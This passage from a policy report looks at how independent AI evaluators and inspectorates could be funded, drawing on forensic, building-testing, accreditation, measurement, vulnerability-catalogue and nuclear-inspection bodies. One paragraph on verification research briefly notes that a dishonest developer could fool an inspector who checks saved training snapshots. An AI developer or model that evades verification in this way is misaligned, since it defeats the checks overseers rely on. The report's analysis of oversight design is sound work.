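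The final evaluation by Gavi, the international vaccine alliance that ran the scheme, supports some of this criticism. It found no evidence that the commitment had accelerated research into new products, and little effect on price competition. It also found that supply had grown and that coverage was probably higher as a result. On this evidence, the commitment did more to expand vaccine production than to encourage the invention of new vaccines.

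The two sides disagree more about whether the price was too high. MSF thinks the companies made more profit than necessary. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, but argue that underpaying is the worse mistake. On one set of assumptions, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse.

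Frontier evaluators face a hold-up problem too, because developers know that an evaluator that has already hired staff and built tests will accept any fee above its direct costs. A government could promise to add £500,000 to the fee for each of the next 60 evaluations of biological risk if the evaluator kept a full team ready. This would cost at most £30 million and let the evaluator hire with more confidence.

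A similar scheme for AI evaluation would still need developers that wanted evaluations, just as the pneumococcal vaccine scheme needed countries that wanted vaccines and donors who would help pay after the extra payments ended. The government would also have to specify what it was buying. A specification for frontier evaluations might be out of date within a year, whereas experts could leave the technical criteria for a pneumococcal vaccine in place for a decade.

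### What separated the cases

| | Did unit cost fall with output? | Did the paying customer gain directly? | How did support end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | Yes | Yes, through cheaper electricity | Tariffs fell steadily, but new systems may still get them |
| Sematech | Not the reason it survived | Yes, through shared research | Members gave up federal money in 1994, and the last came in 1996 |
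| Internet backbone | Yes, as network technology improved | Yes, through a connection | The NSF planned it from 1992 and finished in 1995 |
| GPS | Yes for receivers, no for satellites | Users gain but pay no fee for the signal | It hasn't |
| Synthetic fuels | Hardly tested, because companies built so few plants | Only while oil was expensive | Congress ended it six years early |
| Pneumococcal vaccine | Partly, helped by larger vials | Mostly no, because donors paid for other people's children | The fund closed in 2020, but contracts run to 2029 |

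Whether a program outgrows state support seems to depend most on whether its customers benefit. Sematech survived without a fall in unit costs because its members benefited, while nobody wanted synthetic fuel that cost more than oil. The vaccine scheme reached many children whose families could not have paid, but it still depends on donors.

Six famous cases are weak evidence for any rule, because programmes become famous for how they ended. Suppose governments support 100 technologies, and costs fall with output in half of them. Of those 50, 20 become self-sustaining, compared with 5 of the others. So 60% of the technologies with falling costs fail, but someone who studies only the 25 successes will find that 80% had falling costs, and may think falling costs almost guarantee success.

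The conditions are also much easier to see afterwards. In 1980 an official could have argued that synthetic fuels met all of them, because costs would fall with experience, customers would want a substitute for expensive oil, and the law set a closing date of September 1997. Even while Sematech was doing well, GAO said it was uncertain whether others could repeat that success.

### AI evaluation against the same conditions

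Falling costs are the least promising of the three for frontier evaluation. A solar panel made today does the same job as one made in 2000, so manufacturers can keep applying what they learned, but frontier evaluators have to keep replacing their tests, which makes some of what they learned from the old ones obsolete.

They would also learn slowly because they have so few customers. Suppose developers buy 36 evaluations a year, the generous estimate of what current laws and promises require, and each one costs £1.2 million at the end of the first year. With a 20% learning rate, meaning that the cost falls by 20% each time the total number of evaluations doubles, it would be £960,000 after the second year, £770,000 after the fourth and £610,000 after the eighth. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it will double 21 times between the end of the first year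 and the end of the eighth, and the cost of longer tests would probably cancel out the saving.

Routine checks of customer-service chatbots have a better chance of becoming self-sustaining, because an evaluator can reuse its methods for many similar customers, and those customers benefit directly from the results. A government could reasonably support such evaluators for a few years and expect some to survive afterward.

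Developers also gain directly from some kinds of frontier work. Shared testing software, for example, saves each of them from building its own, and a consortium like Sematech might pay for it. Tests for bioweapons risk mainly protect other people, so they still need a legal duty, a levy or permanent public funding.

A credible exit from support is the condition governments can influence most, but the hoped-for timetable looks short. Thurnherr and colleagues wanted some temporary support for evaluators to last two to four years. Sematech received federal money for almost twice as long as planned, the NSF supported its network for about a decade, and Germany has subsidised new solar panels for 26 years. Of these programmes, only the synthetic fuels programme lost its support within six years, and it had failed.

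The NSF's example suggests announcing the end of support well in advance and making sure that other suppliers are ready first. For chatbot checks, a government could reduce its grants as private sales grow, much as Germany cut its tariffs faster when people installed more panels. It would also need to persuade evaluators that it won't stop early. The 1980 law's promise did not save the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, but the government still had to honour the corporation's contracts after Congress abolished it. An evaluator deciding whether to hire a biosecurity team should therefore trust a signed five-year contract more than a law promising that its sponsor will last.

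## Public testing bodies that were told to earn their income

An AI institute is more like a state laboratory than a solar panel factory, and Britain has made several state laboratories fund themselves from fees. The Forensic Science Service covered its costs for a time and then closed. The Building Research Establishment is still in business, but a public inquiry condemned its fire testing. The UK Accreditation Service has supported itself for three decades. Other bodies, including the national measurement laboratories, still need public money for work that no customer will pay for.

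### A forensic laboratory with one kind of customer

The Forensic Science Service (FSS), a Home Office agency, examined evidence such as bloodstains and seized drugs for the 43 police forces of England and Wales. It had to recover its costs from fees. According to the National Audit Office's *Improving Service Delivery* (2003), in 2001-02 the FSS employed 2,700 people and covered its £122 million running costs by earning £128 million, over 90% of it from police forces. It charged £110 an hour to attend a crime scene and £195 to search an item for body fluids.

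The Home Office was supporting demand at the time, having committed £182 million to help the police add more DNA profiles to the national database. It later described the resulting market as artificially inflated. The police also had reason to look for other suppliers, because the FSS took an average of 35 days to complete its forensic work, against a target of 24.

In 2002 police chiefs stopped treating the FSS as their preferred supplier. The next year a Home Office review recommended turning it into a partnership with private investors, according to a chronology read out in the Commons (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 27th February 2012*, 2012). The FSS became a government-owned company in 2005 but never entered the partnership.

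The FSS then lost market share in every tender. The Home Office's *The Government Response to the Seventh Report* (2011) attributes this to costs the company inherited from its years as an agency. The market was also shrinking, because competition had lowered prices and the police were sending fewer samples. In December 2010 the government announced that it would close the company, which it said was losing about £2 million a month.

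The Commons science committee objected to the estimate that the Forensic Science Service was losing £2 million a month. It said the average over the past year was lower and that the estimate ignored savings expected from a reorganisation already under way. The Home Office replied that the figure was accurate for the nine months before the decision. In a 2012 debate, the committee's chair indicated that the loss was closer to £1 million a month (Parallel Parliament, *Forensic Science Service Debate*, 2012).

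The Home Office expected the closure to cost around £100 million, including redundancies and some operating losses. That equals about four years of losses at £2 million a month, or eight years at £1 million a month. Closure could still have been cheaper if the losses had continued, and the committee agreed that an orderly closure was better than bankruptcy. A government that expects a laboratory to fund itself from fees should also budget for the cost of the laboratory failing.

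### When the customer can do the work itself

A committee of MPs thought the police were undermining the forensics market by doing more forensic work themselves, but the Home Office said this had made very little difference (UK Parliament, *MPs criticise government plans for Forensic Science Service closure*, 2011).

Later figures partly support both sides. The National Audit Office's *The Home Office's oversight of forensic services* (2014) estimates that police spending on outside suppliers fell from £104 million in 2012-13 to £81 million in 2014-15, while in-house spending rose from £113 million to £122 million. Even if the whole £9 million increase replaced outside work, it would explain only about two-fifths of the £23 million fall. Smaller budgets and more selective testing presumably explain much of the rest.

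But police spending may understate how much work moved in-house. Private firms complained that police laboratories could use police buildings for free and put off the cost of accreditation. Suppose a test costs £200, including £40 for the building. A private firm has to charge at least £200, whereas a police laboratory that leaves out the building can report £160. The police would seem to save £40 by doing the test themselves, though the taxpayer might save nothing.

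Frontier developers can also test their models themselves, using staff they already employ and who don't have to negotiate for access. An independent evaluator therefore competes with its own customers. A developer comparing prices may count only the extra hours its own staff would spend and leave out the value of an independent test.

### The market that replaced the FSS

In 2011 the government could point to real gains from competition, which it said had made forensic work faster and cheaper and had raised quality standards. But in 2019 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Forensic science and the criminal justice system* described the market as "becoming dysfunctional" and warned that major suppliers would go out of business.

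A holding company bought the forensic supplier Key Forensic Services out of administration in 2018. Another supplier, Cellmark, ran into financial trouble in 2024, and its larger rival Eurofins bought it that August. In the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), Mark Pearse, a director of Eurofins' forensic business, blamed Cellmark's trouble on old contracts priced far below its costs. He said police chiefs had estimated that a disorderly exit would cost taxpayers about £30 million.

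Pearse estimated that the market for traditional forensic work grew from £60-65 million in 2019 to £100-110 million in 2025, mainly because suppliers raised their prices. He has an interest in arguing that the old prices were too low, but some suppliers' failures support that view. Suppliers with high fixed costs bid against one another until some failed, and the survivors then charged more. The same could easily happen to evaluators with few customers.

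By February 2026 Eurofins had more than 80% of the external forensic science market, according to WiredGov's *Collapsing forensic science system is a national scandal in the making*, which reprints a notice about a new Lords report. The Lords committee worried that the forensic regulator might hesitate to punish a company the courts can't do without. The regulator had no legal power to enforce its standards until Parliament passed an act in 2021, and it still has only 14 staff.

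The way police forces buy forensic work has also affected its quality. Pearse described a £40 million tender that covered 12 kinds of work, and none of its roughly 18 questions covered a supplier's capability in a particular field. Ecologists, who might study plant traces at a crime scene, had so little space to explain what they could do that price effectively decided the outcome.

Rare specialisms suffer most from this sort of buying. Fibres, glass, gunshot residue and similar traces account for about 4% of revenue at Eurofins' British forensic business and 1% at Key Forensic Services. The forensic scientist Angela Gallop told the Lords that investigators would never have solved the murder of Stephen Lawrence without textile fibres. Yet police forces now order so little fibre analysis that suppliers struggle to justify keeping the experts. An evaluator specialising in bioweapons risk could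 have the same problem if developers bought few tests for several years and then urgently needed one.

Privatisation was only one cause of the decline. Police budgets fell in the same years, and much of the backlog of more than 20,000 digital devices is work that police forces do mostly in-house. A state service might have struggled too. Pearse pointed out that the Netherlands Forensic Institute, a well-funded public body, overspent its €114 million budget in 2024. Still, the market was supposed to support itself, and Gallop told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the Home Office had intervened in at least six major market and quality failures since 2017.

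The government plans to bring forensic work together in a National Forensics Service. It will not be fully in place until 2034, 22 years after the FSS closed (Miller 2026, *Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice*). The Lords committee wants the new service to be strictly separate from the police, because scientists who work for investigators may unconsciously favour the investigators' theories. The government has been less keen on this separation.

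### Fire tests and Grenfell Tower

The Building Research Establishment (BRE) began in 1921 as a government laboratory. It tested materials, investigated fires and advised ministers on building regulations. The government privatised it in 1997, and it has since relied on fees from manufacturers and contracts from government departments. A charitable trust owns it, so it had no shareholders seeking a dividend, and the pressure to earn money came from its need for customers.

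In June 2017, a fire spread up the cladding of Grenfell Tower in London and killed 72 people. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, found that privatisation had exposed BRE to "unscrupulous product manufacturers", according to Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell*.

The inquiry reasoned that BRE's loose procedures made it easy to manipulate, and that its need for customers discouraged it from tightening them. Senior BRE staff advised manufacturers on how to meet the criteria of tests that BRE then carried out. The inquiry concluded that in some cases BRE put accommodating existing customers ahead of rigour and public safety.

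One of those customers was Celotex, which made most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower. Its product failed a large fire test at BRE in early 2014. A few months later Celotex passed with a test wall that included extra fire-resistant boards, but BRE's report did not mention the boards, so readers could not know that the result depended on them.

Commercial pressure explains only part of what went wrong, because the inquiry traced BRE's poor fire-testing work back to 1991, six years before privatisation. Working for the state did not guarantee openness. In 2001 the government commissioned BRE to test cladding panels with the same kind of plastic core as those later fitted to Grenfell Tower. The panels burned violently, but the government did not publish the result or tighten the rules. Luke Bisby, an expert witness to the inquiry, still counted the 1997 privatisation as one of the clear factors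 behind the regulatory failure, according to The Construction Index's *Bisby report sets out Grenfell regulatory failings* (2022).

BRE told the Grenfell Tower Inquiry that it had improved its guidance, standards, practices and processes. The inquiry also lists a 2023 letter from BRE's solicitors about certification and Kingspan, another insulation manufacturer. Better record-keeping would make an omission like the one in the Celotex report less likely, but it would not change who pays for the tests.

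The Grenfell inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would also test and certify products. The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post-privatisation failings* describes this as a call to replace private certification with state certification. In 2025 the government agreed to create a regulator but declined to let it certify products, saying this would give the regulator its own conflict of interest.

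AI evaluators should note that BRE gave advice to its customers. A developer naturally wants the people who found a weakness in a safeguard to help fix it, and their help may well make the model safer. But an evaluator that advises on a safeguard and then tests it is partly judging its own work. It would be safer for one firm to give the advice and another to decide whether the safeguard passes.

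### An accreditor without competitors

The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) assesses whether laboratories, inspectors and certifiers are competent and impartial. Forensic laboratories, for instance, needed accreditation before they could take over the Forensic Science Service's work. The government created UKAS in 1995 by merging two older accreditation services into a private company.

UKAS gets its income from fees paid by the organisations it assesses. It charges for its assessors' working time and some of their travel, and some customers also pay an annual fee, according to its *Standard terms of business*. It made a pre-tax profit of £2.4 million in 2019-20, even though the pandemic began at the end of that year (UKAS, 2021).

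UKAS's customers pay it directly, just as manufacturers pay BRE. But ministers recognise UKAS as the sole national accreditation body, under an agreement set out by the Department for Business and Trade (2023), so a laboratory that fails an assessment can't turn to a more lenient British accreditor. UKAS therefore loses little by being strict, and R in the earlier inequality, the profit an examiner gives up by reporting honestly, is close to zero.

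The same status protects UKAS's income. Regulators and public buyers often require accredited suppliers, which keeps demand steady, and UKAS has no competitor to undercut its prices. It also serves many industries, so if one stopped needing accreditation, fees from the others could still sustain it.

A monopoly like this could overcharge, so the law requires UKAS to operate as a non-profit. UKAS's *Our governance* describes it as a company limited by guarantee, so it has members instead of shareholders. One member is the professional body for trading standards officers (UKAS, 2025). Accreditors from other countries also review UKAS's work, which gives it a reason to keep up its standards even without a competitor.

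These arrangements have kept UKAS solvent and removed the temptation to please customers, but they have not always made it thorough. The second volume of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* found that UKAS's assessments of the organisations that certified building products had lacked rigour and had relied too much on those organisations being candid.

An accreditor for AI evaluators could probably support itself if the law required developers to use accredited evaluators. Adding AI to an existing accreditor would be cheaper than starting a new one. If a new body cost £3 million a year and had 30 evaluators to accredit, each would have to pay £100,000 a year, which a small firm would struggle to afford. An established accreditor already has offices, managers and procedures, and might need only a few extra specialists. But accreditation fees would fund only the checking of evaluators,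 who would still need customers for their tests.

### Measurement, where only some of the work has buyers

The National Measurement System keeps Britain's units of measurement accurate and consistent with those of other countries. DSIT plans to spend £131 million on it in 2026/27, rising to £145 million in 2029/30, an average increase of 3.4% a year. The largest laboratory in the system, the National Physical Laboratory, still depends on public money more than 120 years after it opened.

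The laboratory does earn fees from services that directly benefit the buyer. A manufacturer can pay it to compare an instrument, such as a thermometer, with the national standard and certify how inaccurate the instrument is. The laboratory also sells training, advice and research.

Public money pays for work that no customer orders, such as maintaining the national standard, comparing it with other countries' standards and finding ways to make it more precise. It also pays for the laboratory's radio time signal, which anyone with a suitable receiver can use for free.

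The laboratory would struggle to cover its costs by charging more for certificates, because most of the people who benefit are not its customers. Suppose one standard costs £1 million a year to maintain and 50 commercial laboratories have an instrument checked against it. Each would have to pay £20,000. If those laboratories then check 100,000 instruments for other people, £10 per instrument would cover the cost, but the national laboratory has no contract with their owners. If it tried to collect the full amount from the 50 laboratories, some would use a foreign institute instead, because countries recognise one another's certificates.

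Selling a laboratory does not remove this cost. The government privatised the Laboratory of the Government Chemist in 1996 but still funds the resulting company, LGC, to work on national standards for chemical measurement.

AI evaluation has similar layers. A hospital might pay a firm to test its software, and the firm might pay a specialist to check its methods. But research into whether a test measures what it is meant to measure is a public good. An institute could therefore charge for certificates and advice, as the measurement laboratories do, and still need a grant for that research.

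### Europe's subsidised test sites for AI

The European Union has set up four Testing and Experimentation Facilities, where companies can try out AI products that are nearly ready for the market. They specialise in health, farming, manufacturing and cities, and have sites in 16 member states. Each has a budget of €40 million to €60 million, according to the European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs)*. Half comes from the EU's Digital Europe programme. The rest can come from national and regional governments, other EU funds and the facilities' own resources, so public money may cover nearly all of the budget.

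The facilities started work in January 2023 with five years of funding, which will end around December 2027. After that, they are supposed to rely much more on their own income. Connected Automated Driving's *AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities for Smart Cities & Communities* (2026) already calls the network for cities "permanent", but there seem to be no published figures for the facilities' fee income and no evaluation of whether they could operate without grants.

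Sales figures alone would be hard to interpret, because small companies can often use the facilities at a discount. For example, a facility with a budget of €50 million over five years has €10 million a year. If it provides 500 tests a year, each one costs €20,000. Customers who get a 75% discount pay €5,000, so the facility earns €2.5 million and appears to be busy. When the subsidy ends, it has to charge four times as much. If only 100 customers are willing to pay €20,000, its income falls to €2 million, but it still has to pay for most of its buildings and equipment.

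Before their funding ends, the facilities could test whether customers would pay more by offering a smaller discount to some of them, chosen at random, and counting how many still buy. If many do, governments can reduce the grants with some confidence. If few do, governments will have to decide whether the tests are worth funding permanently.

These facilities have better commercial prospects than a frontier evaluator, because a company will sell more farm robots if they work in a muddy field. The EU experiment will therefore give useful evidence about routine AI assurance, but much less about tests that mainly protect third parties.

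### The software catalogue that nearly lost its funding

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that a software company, a hospital and a security firm can tell when they mean the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit, manages the catalogue, which has run with federal funding since 1999, according to CPO Magazine's *CVE Program Gets Stay of Execution With Last-Minute Contract Extension for MITRE*.

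Unlike the FSS, CVE has never had to fund itself from fees, but its sponsor nearly stopped paying. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that federal funding would run out the next day. Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which pays for the catalogue, extended the contract late that night. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reports that the expiring contract was worth $57.8 million and the extension was for 11 months. CISA did not respond to questions about what would happen afterwards.

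Without waiting to find out, members of the catalogue's board announced a non-profit foundation that could take it over and draw on more than one funder. The following month, the EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own database, which it had planned before the scare. CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* described rival organisations forming to replace the existing system.

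Several catalogues with separate funders would be harder to shut down, but the same flaw might then have a different number in each. The catalogue is valuable because everyone uses the same one, so MITRE would find it hard to charge for access. Some users would switch to a free alternative, which would make the original less useful to those who stayed.

Hundreds of organisations, many of them software companies, already do part of the work at their own expense by assigning numbers to flaws in their own products. MITRE needs money mainly for coordination and for the flaws that nobody else handles. AI developers could share the work of cataloguing model failures in the same way, though someone would have to check that they did not leave out embarrassing ones.

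The US government seems to have made the catalogue's funding more secure, though it still comes mainly from a single sponsor. In January 2026, officials told the catalogue's board that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to an article reposted on longform.social, whose sources describe the new arrangement as more durable. The catalogue has been luckier than most grant-funded bodies, because so many companies use it that a threat to its funding caused an outcry within hours. But few people outside AI policy would notice if the American government's AI testing centre lost its $10 million.

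### Where AI evaluators would fit

AI evaluators today are in much the same position as the FSS before it closed. They have a small number of powerful customers, who can choose another supplier or do the work themselves. Public money pays for much of the demand for their work, though through grants instead of police budgets.

A compulsory audit like the one in Illinois would guarantee some demand. But if developers can choose their auditor, auditors will be in a position like BRE's, with customers who need a pass and can go elsewhere for one. To be as secure as UKAS, an evaluator would need a legal monopoly or a public body that assigned its work, along with limits on its fees. It would also need regular outside checks, given what the Grenfell inquiry found about UKAS.

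| | Guaranteed demand | Competition on price | Public customer | Protected independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic Science Service | No, the police could use rivals or their own laboratories | Yes, through tenders | Yes, police forces supplied over 90% of income in 2001-02 | Partly, through accreditation, but the regulator had no legal powers |
| Building Research Establishment | Partly, because manufacturers needed test results to sell products | Yes, for much of its work | Partly, through government research contracts | No, customers chose and paid it |
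| UK Accreditation Service | Yes, where regulators or buyers require accreditation | No, it is the sole national accreditor | Some, such as police laboratories | Yes, through its legal status, non-profit duty and foreign reviewers |
| National Measurement System | Only through government funding for the standards themselves | Some for certificates, none for keeping the standards | Yes, DSIT | Partly, because other countries compare their standards with Britain's |
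| EU test sites for AI | No | Little so far, because subsidies lower the prices | Governments pay most of the cost, but the users are mainly companies | Largely untested, because they help companies develop products |
| CVE catalogue | Wide use, but users don't pay | No, it is free | Yes, CISA pays | Weak, because it has one main sponsor |

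## Checks only a state can run, and states that promote what they check

Britain's measurement laboratories still need a grant because nobody will buy some of their work. Private firms couldn't do some AI evaluation even if someone would pay for it, because they couldn't legally see the secrets they would need or another country wouldn't let them in. This work has to stay with governments, and most governments that check AI also want their countries to build and use more of it.

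### Nine industries compared

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), the study mentioned at the start, covers nine auditing regimes. Eight are American, ranging from aircraft certification to radio devices, and the ninth is the EU's rules for large online platforms. The study rates each industry low, medium or high (1, 2 or 3) on up to seven factors. Four of these make a check "critical": uncertain risks, severe harm to outsiders, sensitive information, and claims that are expensive to verify. The other three are public interest, market concentration and the rarity of the skills needed.

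Cybersecurity at nuclear plants averaged 2.66 and aviation 2.43, while financial accounting and radio devices both averaged 1.43. Officials do much of the checking themselves in the industries with averages near the top. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors.

Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a procedure for choosing auditors. A government first decides whether a check is critical. If it is, a public body or an auditor appointed by one should do it. If it isn't, the government chooses an auditor that already has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently. For AI, they propose that public bodies take part directly in tests that concern national security and need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public supervision could audit companies' governance and security, and run tests that need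 only a model's answers. Public budgets and industry fees would share the cost.

The study shows who does the checking but doesn't measure how well they do it. Some of its ratings are also crude. For instance, it rates public interest by counting news search results. AI's average could be from 1.7, below power-grid security, to 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could reach opposite answers using the same procedure.

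The staffing estimates are rough too. Stein and colleagues scaled each regime to an American AI industry with $25 billion in revenue. They estimated that regulators would need 100 to 200 staff if AI were regulated like medical devices, 600 to 900 if it were regulated like aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 if it were regulated like nuclear cybersecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic alone now have combined reported annualised revenue of more than $105 billion, so the same method would give at least four times as many staff. The number of models and the difficulty of testing them probably affect staffing needs more than revenue does, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

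A state can gradually pass checks to private auditors. In several industries, including aviation and healthcare, officials did this as they learned from continued access to companies' information and wrote more standardised guidelines. This will be harder to repeat for frontier AI while evaluators have to keep replacing their tests.

### Sorting two tests

Thurnherr and colleagues adapt this approach to decide who should build a particular AI test. They first ask who has the expertise, secret information, model access and money to build it. Among those candidates, they then ask who would be fastest or most efficient, and who is independent enough for the stakes. If a candidate has a conflict of interest, they ask whether officials would notice that its test didn't work.

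The paper's appendix applies the method to tests of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons and whether it helps with cyber attacks.

| | Bioweapons instructions | Cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Very specialised, with relevant experts in government | Available inside and outside government |
| Information | May be classified | Mostly unclassified |
| Model access | Close to full access | Inputs and outputs only |
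| Possible harm to outsiders | Severe | Severe |
| Standard methods | Few | Few |
| Who should build it | State institutes | Several third parties with public funding, and perhaps developers |

Secrecy is the deciding factor in the bioweapons case because the first step excludes everyone without clearance and extensive access, which leaves hardly anyone to compare in the second. But a state laboratory can do the work without taxpayers paying for it. A levy could fund the test, or the laboratory could bill the developer for its staff's hours, as the American nuclear regulator does.

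By contrast, private specialists can build the cyber test, but Thurnherr and colleagues want public bodies to fund them, and might also require developers to build some tests that officials can verify. So the government may still have to pay for a test that is built outside its laboratories. Cyber testing has better commercial prospects, though, because developers already pay firms to break into their systems.

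Even an ordinary cyber test can require government involvement. If a model finds a working attack on the software that controls a power grid, the evaluator needs officials with security clearance it can report the details to, and probably shouldn't publish them for some time.

The share of evaluation work that only a state can do may be fairly small. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against exaggerating the need for clearances, since researchers can build many biological tests, such as tests of whether a model can troubleshoot a laboratory method, without secret information. Suppose a fifth of AISI's planned £60 million a year, or £12 million, pays for work that needs secret information, and judging private evaluators' tests costs another £8 million. The government would still need a £20 million institute even if private evaluators took over everything else.

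### When the customer is another country

Suppose two governments agree not to train models above a certain size. Each wants to know whether the other is complying, but neither will admit its rival's inspectors without a treaty that sets out what they may see. Other countries benefit if both comply, whether or not they paid for the inspections. Private companies can sell the inspectors satellite photographs or measuring instruments, but governments have to pay for them.

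Nuclear inspections already work this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors carry out almost 3,000 field checks a year, and its safeguards cover some 180 countries, according to the Korea Times opinion article *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026).

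Member states pay most of the IAEA's costs through assessed contributions, compulsory shares of an agreed budget. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for running verification. The agency expects to recover only €1.5 million under its safeguards agreements, less than 1% of that verification budget.

Members agreed to hold the budget at its 2025 level in cash terms, although the agency had estimated that the prices it pays would rise by 3.8% a year. At that rate, €171.4 million in 2027 will buy what about €159 million bought in 2025. The yearly budget also understates the agency's full cost, because at the end of 2023 the agency owed €409 million in future health insurance for former staff and had set nothing aside for it.

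### Members who pay late

A legal duty to pay does not guarantee payment. In May 2026, the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) put unpaid contributions to the International Atomic Energy Agency's regular budget at €124.2 million, about 28% of a year's assessment. A month later, the European Union warned in *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, and that more than half of its members had not yet paid for the year.

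Together, the United States and China owe 45% of the contributions, about €198 million, and The Korea Times reports that both have increasingly failed to pay on time. Such dependence on two payers would worry a financial auditor. It matters less for the agency in one respect, because both countries already have nuclear weapons and most safeguards work concerns countries that don't. But either could still pressure the agency over an inspection of an ally or rival.

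Members more than two years in arrears can lose their votes. A large contributor can pay every bill several months late without reaching that limit, so the rule gives it little reason to pay promptly. Because inspectors must be paid every month, an AI inspectorate funded in the same way would need a large cash reserve from the start.

Voluntary contributions fill some of the gaps. For 2026 the IAEA lists another €51.3 million of verification work that the regular budget does not cover, including €11.1 million of capital spending. The €51.3 million is almost a quarter of its planned verification spending. The agency's nuclear security work, which helps countries protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage, depends much more on money from outside the regular budget. The regular budget provides €7.3 million for this work, and the agency has to find the other €43 million elsewhere.

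Donors can stop giving, or pay only for the work that interests them. Voluntary contributions are therefore too uncertain to pay for permanent inspectors, and a poor way to fund inspections that a large donor would prefer not to happen.

The test-ban monitoring network is cheaper and has a narrower task. The organisation that runs it, also in Vienna, was set up in 1996 to prepare for a treaty banning nuclear test explosions. More than 300 stations and laboratories measure vibrations in the ground, sea and air, or check for radioactive particles and gases. Governments fund the work through assessed contributions, and the budget has been around $130 million a year. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, although the treaty has never come into force.

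Governments have still chosen what to pay for. In 2001 the United States said it would stop contributing to preparations for on-site inspections, but it kept paying for the monitoring stations. Japan, a neighbour of North Korea, gave about $2.4 million in 2017, largely for mobile equipment that detects radioactive gases.

Money also can't guarantee inspectors access. IAEA inspectors had to leave Iran after the bombing of its nuclear sites in June 2025. The Korea Times reported in September 2026 that they were inspecting the Bushehr power plant but still waiting to return to other facilities, which paying every overdue bill would not have gotten them into. In a June statement to the IAEA's board, the agency's head described the conflict's "detrimental effect on the nuclear safeguards regime" (IAEA, 2026).

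### Public research on verifying AI

AI has no equivalent of the nuclear inspectorate, and the methods such a body would need are mostly still being researched. In 2021 a University of Toronto group with Canadian public funding proposed that a developer save regular snapshots of a model during training, with a record of the data used between them. An inspector would pick a few intervals, repeat the training and check that the results nearly matched the saved snapshots. Two years later, members of the same group showed that a dishonest developer could still fool the inspector.

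Another technique proves that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model's weights. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo, a public university in Canada, produced such a proof in under 15 minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters. That could be useful for occasional checks on which model a company is running, but it would be far too slow to check every answer from a popular chatbot.

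Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds mathematical ways to show that an AI system will stay within safe limits, through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. These methods may eventually help a power company that wants to use AI to balance its grid, but finding out whether a foreign government has trained a model it promised not to train is a different task.

None of these techniques would find a data centre that a government had hidden. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with undeclared sites, but they can look for traces of nuclear material. An AI inspectorate would probably have to combine records of chip sales and electricity use, satellite images, and information from intelligence agencies, which have their own reasons to keep secrets. A company might buy a tool that proves which model it is running, since its customers could want to know, but a search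 for secret data centres has no obvious commercial buyer.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described verification as underdeveloped in November 2026. They want AISI to consider a research programme on it with ARIA, partly because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers and could act as an honest broker. China might doubt Britain's neutrality, because AISI quickly lost access to American models when the White House asked developers to withhold them. Still, a method that any country can inspect and repeat would not require much trust in the country that funded it.

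### The Atomic Energy Commission

A state with the money and skills to check a technology may still not want to know the result. In 1954 Congress told the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already made the country's nuclear weapons, to encourage companies to build nuclear power stations. The AEC also had to license those stations and protect the public from them.

The conflict appeared early, in 1956, when a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The AEC's own advisory committee doubted there was enough information to show that the reactor would be safe. The commission gave the companies a construction permit anyway and at first withheld the committee's report. Trade unions challenged the permit in court, but the Supreme Court ruled for the commission in 1961. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but this did not harm the public.

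Critics also objected to how the AEC spent its research money. The division that developed new reactors controlled much of the safety research, and its leaders cared most about the breeder, a new type of reactor. Researchers studying emergency cooling for ordinary reactors complained that they were short of money. Around 1970, small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency water might not reach an overheated core as planned. At hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own scientists said that its cooling rules rested on weak evidence.

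Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. From January 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handled licensing and safety and had its own research office. Another agency, which soon became part of the Department of Energy, took over reactor development and weapons. The people responsible for safety no longer competed with the breeder for research money inside the same agency, and a failed reactor project no longer embarrassed them.

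The split did less to change how the regulators worked. Many of the NRC's staff came from the old commission. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, and that it was too preoccupied with licensing plants to pay enough attention to overall safety. The old arrangement continued at the weapons plants, where the Department of Energy both ran the plants and oversaw their safety. In 1988, after serious problems at several sites, Congress created an independent board to review the plants, but the board can only make recommendations.

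Supporters of nuclear power argue that the split went too far. A regulator takes the blame for an accident but gets little credit for cheap electricity, so it may demand precautions that cost more than they are worth. High construction costs and public opposition also held back American reactors, so it is hard to say how much the NRC contributed. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. Legislators can therefore give even a separate agency a partly promotional duty.

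### Two duties in Vienna

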